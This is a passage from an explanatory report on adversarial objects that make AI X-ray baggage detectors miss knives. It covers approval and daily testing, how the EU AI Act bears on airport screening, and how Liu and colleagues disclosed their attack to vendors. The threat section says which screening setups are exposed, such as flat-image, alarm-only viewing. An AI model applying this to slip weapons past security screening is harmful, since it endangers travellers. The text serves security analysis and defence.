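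Testing has to continue after approval, because a machine can wear out or drift from its settings. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) describes an older American protocol. At certification, testers used a standard set of bags to measure the probabilities of detection and false alarm. For daily checks, the council gave the example of a test article with several simulated explosives among common materials such as food and clothes.

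A daily check with a test article shows whether the machine still performs as it did when it was approved. A weakness to adversarial objects would usually have been present then, so the machine would pass the check every day despite it. A software update could also introduce a new weakness without changing the result for the test article.

European law also provides for checks on the checkpoint as a whole. EUR-Lex's *Civil aviation security* says the basic aviation security regulation includes national quality control programmes and unannounced inspections by the Commission. Inspectors who sent a bag with an adversarial object through a working lane would test the software, the staff and their response to an alarm together. A laboratory test of the software alone cannot test all three, and neither can threat image projection if the system inserts the fictional threat after the software has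 analysed the scan.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act affects airport screening mainly by amending Regulation 300/2008, the basic regulation on aviation security. The amendment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 102*, requires the Commission to take into account the act's requirements for high-risk AI systems when it adopts detailed rules on the specifications, approval and use of security equipment that involves AI. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026 under the amended *Article 113*.

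Those requirements include Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must address several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. An object designed to make a baggage detector miss a knife fits this description well.

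Article 102 places a duty on the Commission when it writes new rules, but does not require manufacturers or airports to test for adversarial objects. The wording "taken into account" also leaves the Commission free to add an adversarial test to the detailed standards or to decide that existing tests and human checks are enough. ECAC first listed SeeTrue's software in January 2026 and Smiths Detection's in April, before the duty applied, and Article 102 does not require either company to repeat its evaluation.

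The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, but the 2024 text places aviation security equipment in a group of products that the act regulates mostly through sector-specific laws. Unless the Commission changes the aviation rules, Article 15 should not apply to a baggage detector just because that date has passed.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps to determine whether a system is high-risk. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restricts the term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, which excludes software that serves only convenience or efficiency. Finding weapons is clearly a safety purpose, even though manufacturers advertise baggage detectors partly as a way to shorten queues. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*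 (2026) adds that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The narrower definition may matter little at airports, because Article 102 refers to AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. But the article applies only to civil aviation, so it creates no duty for the software at railway stations, which also use the type of scanner that Liu and colleagues tested.

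### How serious the threat is

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that such attacks pose serious threats in a safety-critical setting. They add in their ethics statement that a real attacker would still find it difficult to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check the luggage. These statements are compatible because the first is about the detector and the second is about the whole checkpoint.

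The attack is a concern because printed objects caused a large loss of accuracy on a real scanner, and approval tests for average performance could miss such a weakness. However, the attacker needs a good surrogate model and has to keep everything in place, and a screener may recognise the knife or become suspicious of an odd piece of metal. The chance that a screener would notice was a strong counterargument in 2023, but it applies only if somebody looks at the image.

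In EU airports, the current rules happen to keep the published attack away from software that clears bags alone. The attack works on flat images, and a screener has to view every flat image of cabin baggage. Software can clear bags alone only in combination with an EDS, and the systems that have passed ECAC's tests all use CT, where X-Adv's objects would probably lose much of their effect. An attack that worked on CT would remove this protection. An operator elsewhere that used alarm-only viewing with flat images would already lack it, and Liu and colleagues' results are most worrying for that combination.

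Liu and colleagues disclosed their results and countermeasures to two companies that provide X-ray security inspection and to a user at an airport checkpoint. They advised the companies to attack their own detectors using X-Adv, with full knowledge of the models, and to train stronger versions. This is sensible because a manufacturer has the weights that an outside attacker lacks and can look for the worst case before anyone else does. They also urged the airport to pay attention to how it employs human inspectors.

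They report that they helped the companies recognise the problem and take a first step towards adversarial training. Their ethics statement does not name the companies or describe a test of a retrained commercial product, so it is unclear whether the disclosure has changed any detector in service.
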